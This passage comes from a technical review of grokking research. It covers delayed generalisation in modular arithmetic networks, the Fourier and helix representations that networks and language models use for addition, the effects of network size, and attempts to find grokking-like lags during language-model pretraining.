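An informal argument makes the result plausible. If the symbols are interchangeable, the kernel's similarity between two pairs can depend only on which numbers they share, so it cannot reflect the fact that 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer. For an unseen pair (a, b), the informative training examples are those that contain a or b in the same place, and none of them has the right answer, because changing one number always changes the sum. At best, these examples rule out wrong answers, and ruling them out requires a large share of the table.

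Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks with a square activation can generalise from far fewer pairs once they learn features, provided that training keeps their largest weights small. The number of pairs needed grows roughly as $p^{5/3}$, so doubling the modulus $p$ multiplies it by about 3.2, compared with 4 for a kernel method. In their experiments, the kernel hardly changed before the networks fitted the training data and changed drastically afterwards. Shrinking the starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy.

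This gives a reason why the network first finds a solution that fails on new pairs, which the circuit-efficiency theory takes for granted. But the proof only covers how much data a kernel method needs, so it does not predict when a network will stop behaving like one.

### Turning the delay on and off

If the scale of the starting weights controls the delay, researchers can train networks with and without a delay and compare what they learn. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) did this for modular addition with p = 113 in *Grokking vs. Learning*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 70% of the pairs, multiplying all the starting weights by different factors while keeping the data, architecture and weight decay the same. They counted a run as delayed if the network took more than twice as long to generalise as to fit the training data. Runs were delayed only when the factor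 was above about 0.4.

Both kinds of network learned waves. The researchers scored each neuron on how far it concentrated on one frequency. The score is 1 if all of a neuron's weight is on a single wave and about 0.5 if it is split evenly between a sine and a cosine. The average was 0.43 in the delayed networks and 0.53 in the others. This shows that the features were similar, but without ablations it does not show that the networks combined them in the same way.

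The encodings differed more. Manning-Coe and colleagues pruned the networks by setting a growing share of the weights to zero, smallest first, and measured how accuracy changed. Among the networks that generalised without a delay, those with a smaller starting scale kept their accuracy under more pruning, but the scale made no difference in the delayed networks. With stronger weight decay and a small starting scale, they could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. In these extreme cases, however, the concentration on single frequencies fell by almost a factor of ten, so the claim of identical features does not hold there. The link between starting scale and pruning also disappeared when they raised the number of examples per training step from 64 to 200.

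This comparison is stronger evidence about what causes the delay than the earlier one between networks trained on 30% and 60% of the pairs, because here the networks had the same amount of data. They differed in their starting weights, which a researcher who examines only the finished network does not see.

### Can circuit analysis identify the cause?

Defenders of circuit analysis can reasonably reply that different causes can produce similar curves, as the linear cases show and as Gning and Dohmatob also stress. Since the curve alone cannot identify the cause in a given network, researchers have to examine the network's internals.

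A second task in the study by Manning-Coe and colleagues supports this. They trained an image-recognition network on 300 snapshots of a simple model of a magnet, a 16 × 16 grid of cells that each point up or down. The network had to tell ordered grids from disordered ones, and it learned to measure a grid's energy, which depends on how many pairs of neighbouring cells point in opposite directions. Large starting weights again delayed generalisation.

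The two delays looked different inside the networks, which the accuracy curves alone would not have shown. In modular addition, the neurons became more concentrated on single frequencies throughout the plateau, in line with the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues. In the magnet task, the neurons' correlation with the energy stayed flat until the network generalised. During that plateau, the weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would if weight decay were causing nearly all of their movement. The flat correlation is weaker evidence than the rising concentration, because the network could have been improving in a way that the correlation does not capture.

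Examining a network's internals can therefore rule out some causes of the delay. Key frequencies grew in the addition networks during the plateau, which shows that these networks, unlike the linear student, were changing their features. Their delay is therefore not just an effect of the accuracy cut-off.

The reply fails at the next step, because several of the remaining explanations predict the same internal growth. It would appear if a general circuit grew slowly and came to dominate because it needs smaller weights, if the network left the kernel regime late, or if the network amplified a weak initial signal. Restricted and excluded loss track the growth in all three cases but don't show what sets its speed. The best evidence about the speed came from experiments that changed the output scale, the starting weights or the match between the labels and the initial kernel, and none of them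 required knowing the algorithm.

Researchers could learn more from circuit analysis by combining it with such interventions. For example, they could vary α in networks without weight decay and track the key frequencies in each run. If the kernel account is right, a larger α should delay the growth of those frequencies, and until they grow, the initial kernel should predict the network's answers to unseen pairs, including its mistakes.

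## What changes with more terms or a larger network

Most of the networks described so far add two numbers and are small enough to train in minutes. These choices make complete tests possible, but they may also affect when and how the networks generalise.

### From two terms to five

With N terms there are $p^N$ possible inputs, so testing all of them soon becomes impossible. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, kept the number manageable by lowering the modulus as they added terms. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the inputs for each of four tasks:

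| Terms | Modulus | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 9,409 |
| 3 | 31 | 29,791 |
| 4 | 11 | 14,641 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 |

Generalisation came late in all four cases, but the delay became less pronounced as the number of terms grew. Li and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they did not test. A sum of more terms is a more complicated function, so a network of fixed size may be unable to fit even its training examples without learning new features. It would then spend little or no time in the kernel regime.

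The smaller modulus could also have weakened the delay, and so could test examples that contain the same terms as training examples in a different order. If order is ignored, five terms modulo 5 form only 126 different combinations, and a random half of the 3,125 inputs contains all but about three of them. A network that treats the terms as interchangeable could therefore get almost the whole test set right by memorising the training set. With two terms, only about half of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order.

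The same paper gives clearer evidence about the algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds up one contribution per term and raises the total to the power k, where k is the number of terms. Li and colleagues prove that if such a network is wide enough and scores the right answer as far above the others as its weight size allows, every neuron follows a single frequency. Each neuron's output phase is then the sum of its k input phases. With two terms of equal phase, the output phase is double the input phase, as Yip and colleagues found.

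Their proof also gives a number of neurons that is always enough:

1. The score $\cos(w(a_1+\dots+a_k-c))$ expands into $2^k$ products, each with one sine or cosine per term.
2. A neuron can only raise a sum to a power, so the network has to build each product from powers. For two factors, $xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big]$ takes two neurons. For k factors it takes $2^{k-1}$.
3. Each frequency therefore needs $2^{2k-1}$ neurons, and all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies together need $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$.

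For four terms modulo 47, this comes to 2,944 neurons. Li and colleagues trained a network of that width on half of the 4.9 million inputs. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 23 frequencies about evenly. Networks for three and five terms gave similar results, so the wave patterns are not limited to two-term sums.

The recipe becomes impractical for long sums. Adding sixteen numbers modulo 257 would take about 275 billion neurons. The theorem does not show that a network needs this many, and a deeper network could add the numbers in stages.

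### Sums of up to 128 terms

*Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem behind new encryption standards. These attacks depend on long sums modulo q, but the longest sums in the earlier work the paper surveys had six terms. The paper's models added as many as 128 terms, with moduli as large as 974,269.

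Saxena and colleagues used four-layer transformers that received each number as a point on a circle and had to answer with a point on the circle. They then changed the training data and the loss.

Nearly all ordinary random sums are hard, since about 94% of those with 16 terms modulo 257 contain no zeros. Saxena and colleagues trained the models on many examples in which some or most terms were zero, but tested them on ordinary random sums.

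The original loss was the squared distance between the model's point and the correct one. A model that cannot yet solve the task can lower this loss by always answering with the centre of the circle. To prevent this, Saxena and colleagues added the penalty

$$10^{-4}\left(r^2+\frac{1}{r^2}\right)$$

where r is the distance from the centre. It is smallest at r = 1, on the circle itself, and grows without limit near the centre.

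With both changes, accuracy on 16 terms modulo 257 rose from 1.3% to 99.8%, and accuracy on 128 terms was 96.1%. An answer counted as correct if its error was at most 0.5% of the modulus, or at most 1 for modulus 257. Guessing would score about 1%, so the original model had learned essentially nothing. For modulus 974,269, the same rule accepts errors of up to 4,871, so high scores there do not show that a model can find the exact answer.

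The new data accounted for nearly all of the improvement. With the new data and the original loss, accuracy on 16 terms was 99.9%. The penalty helped in a simplified version of the encryption task, where 10 to 20% of attempts recovered the secret with the penalty and none did without it.

For modulus 3,329, Saxena and colleagues also counted how many examples a model needed to reach 90% test accuracy and a low loss, using the best settings they had found for each kind of data:

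| Terms | Ordinary data | Data with extra zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 9 | 7.1 million | 0.45 million |
| 12 | 12.85 million | 0.95 million |
| 15 | 51.1 million | 1.3 million |
| 18 | Never | 1.75 million |

The paper describes the growth as exponential for ordinary data and linear for the new data, though five points are few for such a claim. The table shows that ordinary data can work for 15 terms with suitable settings and enough examples, so the 1.3% result is not a fixed limit on what transformers can learn.

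### Why easier examples help

An example with 14 zeros among its 16 terms is effectively a two-term sum. Short sums have far fewer possible inputs, so the training data can cover a much larger share of them. For instance, only 4,096 inputs have exactly one non-zero number. In a test with 64 terms, the model became accurate on short sums before longer ones.

Saxena and colleagues got similar results when they filled the spare places with a fixed number other than zero, such as 160 for modulus 257. The results seem to depend on some examples containing only a few numbers that vary.

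*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports a similar effect of coverage in networks with 12,000 weights. The task was to compute $ab+cd$ modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs. A single network trained on 160 of them never reached 70% test accuracy in ten runs. In another set-up, one network learned products from 80 of the 100 possible pairs and a second learned sums from 80 pairs. The two together passed 70% in all ten runs with a weight decay of 0.1.

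Practice on the intermediate steps was not enough. A single network trained to write out the two products before the answer, still from only 160 inputs, failed in all ten runs. The success of the two-network version does not always mean it had learned the rule. In most runs, the adding network did much worse on pairs it had not seen, so some of the success came from memorising a nearly complete table.

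### What carries over from two terms

Saxena and colleagues saw no delayed generalisation. Their models learned gradually and did not overfit, which they attribute to training on a tiny share of the possible inputs. For 16 terms modulo 257, they used about 10 million different examples out of some $3.6\times10^{38}$. The small share cannot be the whole reason, because training two-term networks on a small share of inputs lengthens the delay or prevents generalisation. The large number of examples may matter more, since a model that cannot memorise its training set has no memorised solution to replace.

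It is unclear which algorithm these models use. Finding circles in their inputs would not help identify it, because the researchers put them there. The clock algorithm's goal of adding the angles still makes sense, because their sum gives the right answer for any number of terms. But the two-term studies do not show how a network would combine 16 or 128 angles.

The pizza algorithm in its simple form does not extend to three terms. It relies on the direction of the midpoint, and the direction of the average of three points does not determine their sum. The angles 30°, 30° and 30° add up to 90°, as do 0°, 0° and 90°, but the first average points to 30° and the second to about 27°. A network could get around this by adding the terms in stages or by comparing several circles, but someone would have to look inside a trained model to see whether it does.

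Testing every possible sum is also impossible here. Saxena and colleagues tested each model on 100,000 random sums, which measures average accuracy well but could miss a rare type of sum that the model always gets wrong.

### When larger networks start to memorise

The size of the network also affects whether generalisation is delayed. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo a prime, using half of all pairs. The smallest networks could not learn the task. Somewhat larger ones generalised without a delay, and even larger ones memorised the training data before generalising.

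Song and Ye explain this by comparing two times. The memorisation time is how many epochs a network needs to fit random answers containing the same amount of information as the real training set. The generalisation time is how many it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs. Both times get shorter as networks grow, but the memorisation time falls more steeply. A delay should begin at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

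They estimate that these transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. If f is the share of this capacity that the training answers would fill, then

$$\text{memorisation time} \approx 12\,e^{11.1f} \text{ epochs}$$

That is about 37 epochs when f is 0.1 and 3,100 when f is 0.5. For p = 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which a network with 55,000 weights should be able to store. But the fitted formulas for the time to memorise and the time to generalise do not cross until about 240,000 weights. A network between these sizes could memorise the answers, but it reaches the general solution first.

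Across ten primes, the crossing points and the network sizes at which delays began fell in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.988. The delays typically began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point. But some of this agreement follows from the definitions. A delay means that a network fits its training data before it generalises, so the two sizes must roughly agree if random answers take about as long to fit as real ones.

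A prediction about larger primes is a better test. The training set grows with the prime, which slows memorisation, and the formulas predicted that no network size would show a delay in every run above about p = 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). Song and Ye still found five cases with a delay in every run at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Consistent delay therefore disappeared as predicted, but at a larger prime than the estimate of 168.

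Their capacity estimate may also explain why Saxena and colleagues' models did not memorise. A four-layer transformer of that width normally has about 3 million weights, which can store roughly 2.5 million bits, while ten million answers modulo 257 contain about 80 million bits. In another experiment, Saxena and colleagues used only 100,000 different examples, whose answers contain about 0.8 million bits, and the model reached 99.3% accuracy on 16 terms. That model probably could have memorised its examples, so limited capacity does not explain why it generalised.

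### Three laws from 12,000 to 50 million weights

*Small Enough to Know Everything*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Yoshiyuki Ootani, describes 360 transformers with 12,000, 1 million or 50 million weights, trained on tables of 100 sums modulo 10. Before the runs, Ootani wrote down three laws suggested by earlier work with 12,000 weights and set criteria for deciding whether each held at larger sizes. A run succeeded if test accuracy was at least 70% on two checks in a row within 15,000 epochs.

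The table gives the number of successful runs out of 12.

| Condition | 12,000 weights | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rows missing from training | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One row missing | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two rows missing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three rows missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role conflict of 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Role conflict of 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
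| Weight decay 0.3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first law concerns the highest accuracy the training data allow. If a number never appears as the first term during training, the network has no information about what its symbol means in that position and can only guess. With zero, one, two or three numbers missing from the first position, the highest expected accuracy for any method was 100%, 71%, 43% and 14% respectively. The law held, because no run significantly exceeded its limit and success became rarer as the limit fell.

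This is weak evidence about the effect of size. The limit follows mathematically from the data, so a network of any size can exceed it only by luck. Two of the limits were also below the 70% needed for success, and another was barely above it, so success rates were almost certain to fall. A riskier prediction, that larger networks would fall further short of the limit, was wrong.

The second law concerns what Ootani calls role conflict. A symbol may stand for one number as the first term and another as the second, so each position can have its own code. The conflict is the smallest number of swaps that turns one code into the other, and it is 0 when the codes match. Ootani predicted that higher conflict would correlate with later generalisation at every size, and it did, with rank correlations of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.84 from the smallest size to the largest.

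This prediction could have failed more easily, so its success is stronger evidence. But at 50 million weights, every run with a conflict of 4 or 8 failed to generalise, so the correlation there only separates matching codes from conflicting ones. Lower learning rates and three times as much training did not fix this, as at most one of 12 networks with a conflict of 4 generalised in each test.

Larger networks also generalised more slowly when the codes matched. The median time rose from 700 epochs at 12,000 weights to 900 at 1 million and 2,300 at 50 million. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, on most datasets, a language model with 35 million weights reached its accuracy threshold before one with 130 million. But Song and Ye found that larger networks needed fewer epochs for modular division. The arithmetic studies differ in task, depth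 and training settings, so they do not support a general rule about size and speed.

The third law was that a medium amount of weight decay works best. In Ootani's earlier experiments, 20% of networks generalised with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. The new study tested 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, and the law would pass only if 0.1 beat both of the other values. It failed even at 12,000 weights, because every run succeeded at both 0.1 and 0.3.

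Ootani concludes that the earlier pattern depended on the training set-up, because the earlier networks had first trained on ordinary text and the new ones started from random weights. But the earlier collapse occurred at a weight decay of 1.0 and the new study stopped at 0.3, so the law may have failed only because the range was too narrow. The clearest new result is that, at weak weight decay, larger networks were less likely to generalise within the time allowed.

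The three laws don't show whether networks of different sizes use the same algorithm. Networks with 12,000 weights lack even the familiar circles. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* examined 42 networks for addition modulo 7 and 42 for addition modulo 10. Their accuracy had almost no relation to how far their embeddings concentrated on single frequencies. The accurate networks produced regular waves in their outputs, but any network that adds correctly will tend to do so.

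### How much depends on a single run

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, also by Ootani, shows that a tiny change can alter the outcome of a run. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Ootani trained a network from each of 300 random seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four. The two runs used the same data and starting weights, and differed only in the order of some additions.

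Using four threads instead of one changed whether the network generalised for 49 of the 300 seeds. One network's best test accuracy fell from 80% to 0%, while another's rose from 25% to 100%. The total number of successes barely changed, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the total numbers of successes were 86 and 85.

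These differences can easily look like real effects in a small experiment. In Ootani's early runs, the graphics processor seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 45%, but the difference disappeared with more seeds. The same problem could affect any study that compares a few runs and attributes a success or failure to a deliberate change.

Other results in this field may be less fragile. Rounding changed outcomes in settings where some seeds succeeded and others failed, and small changes are less likely to affect the outcome where all 12 runs succeed. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that their modular addition networks, with p = 113, depended much less on the random seed than their magnet networks did. Ootani measured the effect of rounding in only one type of very small network, and both preprints are the work of a single author, so it would be valuable for another group to repeat the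 experiments.

### Other kinds of model

Networks that are not transformers can learn similar waves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) examines modular addition in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. The trained network's last layer contained the cosine and sine of the summed angle at two key frequencies, and the fitted waves were off by less than 1%.

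In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) changed both the model and the way it receives the numbers. They used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to create an image. Pictures of the letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for the sum of their numbers modulo 23. A separate image classifier then read the answer.

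The model trained on 90% of the pairs. Each pair and its mirror image were in the same set, either training or test, so the model could not answer test questions by remembering the reversed sums. With one picture for each letter, generalisation still came long after the model had fitted the training pairs.

The trained model used four key frequencies: 1, 3, 7 and 9. Its attention layer contained separate waves for a and b, and the input to the next layer's neurons contained mainly their products. These products combined according to the formula for adding angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' network. At k = 1, for example, the signal for the cosine of the summed angle was the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, with nearly equal coefficients of about 139,000 and 140,000. The fitted waves explained 87 to 96% of the variance across the eight signals.

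This result is also relevant to whether the clock algorithm occurs naturally. In the transformers that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, the neurons mainly received the midpoint of the two numbers. In this diffusion model, attention multiplies the waves before they reach the neurons, which is much closer to the clock algorithm. However, the evidence comes from fitting waves to the model's activity, and removing those waves would be a stronger test.

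The task became harder when each letter had 256 different pictures. The original one-layer model failed to generalise, and widening it did not help. Kim and colleagues then added a layer before attention, and accuracy on unseen pairs reached 94%. The added layer grouped pictures of the same letter, so attention received inputs closer to the fixed symbols of the original task. A standard two-layer diffusion model also generalised late.

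Kim and colleagues then looked at when the model does the arithmetic as it draws an answer. They replaced the unfinished image with a partly noisy picture of a wrong letter at different points in the 50-step process. The model could still change it to the right letter early on, but never did from step 20 onwards.

The key frequencies faded from the model's activity at about the same point. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the time of their sharpest dispersal closely matched the time when correction failed (R² = 0.84). Kim and colleagues conclude that the model first computes the answer and then improves the picture. The failed corrections alone would be weaker evidence for this, because any noise-removing model is more likely to keep a wrong letter when the picture of it is clearer.

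## Whether language models behave like the small networks

A language model could learn to add numbers with the same algorithm as a small network but without a delay, or it could generalise late on some skill while using a completely different algorithm. Researchers can look for the algorithm in a finished model, but they have to follow the model through training to find a delay.

### Numbers on a helix

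*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looked for the clock algorithm in three open language models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The task was ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models had learned from general text. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 problems, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

The researchers first examined how GPT-J represents a single number. After the first layer, its internal state contained strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a part that grew in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99. A point that circles while moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. They therefore described the state for a number n with nine functions, which are n itself and

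$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big),\ \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big) \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

They included the period of 100 because its signal was strong and because people write numbers in base ten.

The helix could fit the state well without the model using it. To find out whether GPT-J does, they used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one problem into another:

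1. Run the model on a problem such as 23 + 45 and save its state at the first number.
2. Run it on 61 + 45 and record the logit of 68, the answer to the first problem.
3. Run 61 + 45 again with the saved state in place of the state for 61, and measure how much the logit of 68 rises.
4. Repeat step 3 with the helix's approximation of the saved state.

At the most effective layer, the saved state raised the logit by 8.34 on average, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The helix's circles without its straight line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. Removing the helix's directions from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

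This is strong causal evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add, but the helix does not capture everything the model stores about numbers. On three other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a summary of the model's states made from the nine directions in which they varied most.

### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers and proposed three steps:

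1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the text.
2. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLP layers from 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits.

Patching supports this outline. At some layers, the nine functions of a + b reproduced the state at the last position better than a summary with 27 directions. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. One percent of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the inputs to those neurons were replaced with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

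Step 2 is the weak point. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the formulas for adding angles, but they could not isolate this calculation. They treat the a + b helix as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm, but the pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b. The experiments therefore show that GPT-J uses circles to add, but not whether it uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or neither.

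The a + b helix also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because it uses a different type of MLP layer, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. They cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in which language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in individual neurons. A single neuron may fit both accounts. For example, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 follows a pattern with a period of ten, but it also looks like a rule of thumb about last digits.

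### Rough size and last digit

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The researchers first trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it solved 99.74% of the unseen problems. They then applied the model's output weights to its state after each layer to see what it would have answered at that stage. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct number.

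For 15 + 93, some layers raised the logits of all numbers close to 108. Others raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by some number, such as the even numbers. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

The long and short waves complement each other. A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 is still at 0.99993 of its height at 109, so it can hardly distinguish neighbouring numbers. The short waves can, because they identify the last digit. For example, 108 is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and only numbers ending in 8 fit both conditions. But 98 and 118 also end in 8, so the model still needs the long waves to choose among them.

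Zhou and colleagues tested this division of labour by filtering waves out of the layers' outputs. Accuracy did not fall when they removed the short waves from the MLP layers or the long waves from the attention layers. They conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly compute its remainders.

In GPT-J, by contrast, the MLP layers did most of the calculation and attention mainly moved information. The models and their training differ, but Zhou and colleagues' method may also explain part of the disagreement. Their filters remove only what the output weights would turn into a wave, so an MLP layer could still pass a remainder to a later attention layer in a form that the filters miss. Five of GPT-J's 20 important heads do something similar, passing the a + b helix from earlier MLP layers to the logits.

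Both sets of results differ from the clock in the p = 113 network in several ways:

| | Network for addition modulo 113 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Remainder of the sum | Ordinary sum, up to 198 |
| Periods | 113 divided by each key frequency, which varies with the random start | 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
| Straight-line part | None | Present |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80.5% |
| How a and b become a + b | Partly in attention, partly in the ReLU neurons | In the MLP layers, by an unknown method |

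The straight-line part matters because the circles' periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, all divide 100. The numbers 8 and 108 therefore share a point on every circle, and the model needs some other indication of size to tell them apart.

The waves also have a different origin than in small networks. When Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on addition from random weights, it used only long waves and was less accurate. Giving it embeddings from a pretrained model brought its test accuracy to 100%. Pretraining, the initial training on general text, had already supplied the short waves, whereas a small network has to build its circles from examples of the task. If small networks are delayed because they have to build features, a pretrained model can skip much of that work when it is trained on addition.

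### Why pretraining fits the definition badly

To measure a delay, researchers need a fixed training set and unseen examples of the same task. The p = 113 network saw each of its training examples 40,000 times. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, with little repetition. It has no separate training set for a skill such as subject–verb agreement, so researchers cannot identify when it has fitted such a set or test it on held-out examples. A new sentence may also resemble thousands that the model has read.

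Training on text that rarely repeats also removes one likely cause of a delay. Memorising a passage that the model never sees again brings little benefit, so the model may never form a memorised solution that a general one has to replace. Even repeated text might not produce a delay. Nanda argues that the delay appears only when the amount of data is slightly above the critical amount, which varies greatly between circuits. A language model's data would fall in that range for any particular skill only by chance.

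Li, Fan and Zhou's *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* looks for delayed generalisation in large mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) criticises their method on two grounds. Li, Fan and Zhou gave the models extra training before testing them on other tasks, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone. They also defined grokking by the training loss, without a separate validation set. The training loss can show when a model fits its training text, but it provides no matching curve for unseen examples.

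### A substitute for the test set

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* tries to build the missing comparison. The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, up to step 2,000, and tested each one on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model answers correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

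They divided the pairs as follows:

1. From each sentence, take the shortest phrase that contains the difference and the context needed to judge it. Here these are "Paula references" and "Paula reference".
2. Search the text from all 2,000 training steps for both phrases.
3. If either phrase appears word for word, put the pair in the exposed group, which stands in for training data. Otherwise, put it in the unexposed group, which stands in for test data.
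4. Find the first checkpoint at which each group reaches 80% accuracy. The lag is the difference between the two.

The researchers trained the 60-million-weight model three times:

| Grammatical contrast | Lag in steps, runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| "this sketch" / "this sketches" | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb, with the verb changed | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, with the noun changed | 300, 900, not reached |
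| "went bad" / "gone bad" | 500, 600, 500 |
| "There is soon to be" / "There is willing to be" | 500, 400, 400 |
| A second set of determiner–noun pairs | 0, 0, 0 |

They also divided each set of pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. In most runs of the first five contrasts, random groups rarely produced a lag as large as the real one. The main analysis leaves out the sixth contrast, which passed the same selection but showed no lag, so the fairer count is five out of six.

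These six sets are a small part of BLiMP's 67. The researchers excluded 19 sets that the model learned too early, 27 on which it never reached 80%, and then others that did not suit the method. This selection makes sense for finding measurable transitions, but it cannot show how common they are.

The lags are also short by the standards of grokking. The unexposed groups reached 80% at median times of 600 to 1,100 steps. Because the first checkpoint was at step 100, an unexposed group could have taken at most 11 times as long as the exposed one. In the original division experiment, the ratio was about 1,000.

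### What else could cause the lag

Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that do not. The random groups rule out an effect of group size, but they mix common and rare words, so they do not control for this difference. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues (2024) that tracked predictions for a million tokens through five pretraining runs. Models learned tokens earlier if they were frequent or appeared in short, frequent contexts. The exposed group could therefore be ahead because its words are common, even if the model has not memorised any of its phrases.

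The timing makes this explanation more plausible. For the contrast "Paula references" / "Paula reference", the unexposed group reached 80% at a median of 600 steps and lagged the exposed group by 300 to 500 steps. In the median run, the exposed group must therefore have reached 80% by step 300. The model had read at most 15% of its text by then, so some phrases that count as exposed may not have appeared yet. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases whose words are equally common would test memorisation better.

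The study also reports that, as accuracy improved, a few attention heads in the models began to connect the changed word to the word it depends on. In one head, the average share of attention that nouns such as "sketch" gave to "this" rose by 0.81. The researchers did not remove these heads, so it is unclear whether the change caused the improvement.

They also compared the model's states for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The effective rank of the differences rose after the transition, meaning the differences spread over more directions. In Truong's small networks, the effective rank of the embedding fell after the jump. These measurements concern different parts of a model, so they do not contradict each other, but they are not evidence of a shared pattern.

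### The same route with and without a delay

A more controlled experiment suggests that trained models may use the same internal route whether or not generalisation was delayed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers to combine two facts. For example, a model that knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts. The transformers learned 40,000 invented facts and reused the same layer weights several times, and they were not language models.

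Training included every fact, but the two-step training questions used only 95% of them. The test questions used the remaining 2,000 facts. The model answered its training questions correctly by about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge, which is the answer to a question's first step, began to appear in the model's middle layers for test questions as well. Test accuracy levelled off only after about a million training steps.

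The researchers then added training questions that combined reserved facts with ordinary ones, some with the reserved fact first and others with it second. The model generalised within 300,000 steps, and whenever it answered a test question correctly, the right bridge again appeared in its middle layers. Later, this model and the delayed one were equally good at using new facts. He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the route forms early for well-practised facts, and that the delay is the time the model needs to connect the other facts to that route.

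Another run added questions with the reserved facts only in the second position. The accuracy curve again looked like grokking, but the model reached its answers without the bridge appearing in the middle layers, and it could not combine new facts with old ones afterwards. Even the models that did use the bridge had only partly learned the rule. They could use a new fact immediately when it came first, but not when it came second.

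The main evidence that the routes are identical is that the bridge can be decoded from the middle layers, but two models could share that step and differ elsewhere. The researchers also limit their conclusions to models that reuse their layer weights, because ordinary transformers seem unable to learn this task even with very long training. The experiment therefore cannot establish what happens in language models, but it is further evidence that examining a finished algorithm is not enough to tell whether generalisation was delayed.

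### Sudden changes under a smooth curve

In a 2022 write-up with Lieberum, Nanda gives a broader reason why the small networks might still be informative. He argues that sudden improvements, or phase changes, are common when networks build circuits with several parts, because each part is of little use without the others. On random text, for instance, the previous-word head that an induction head relies on has no other use. Training therefore strengthens all the parts slowly at first, but as one part improves, the others become more useful and progress accelerates.

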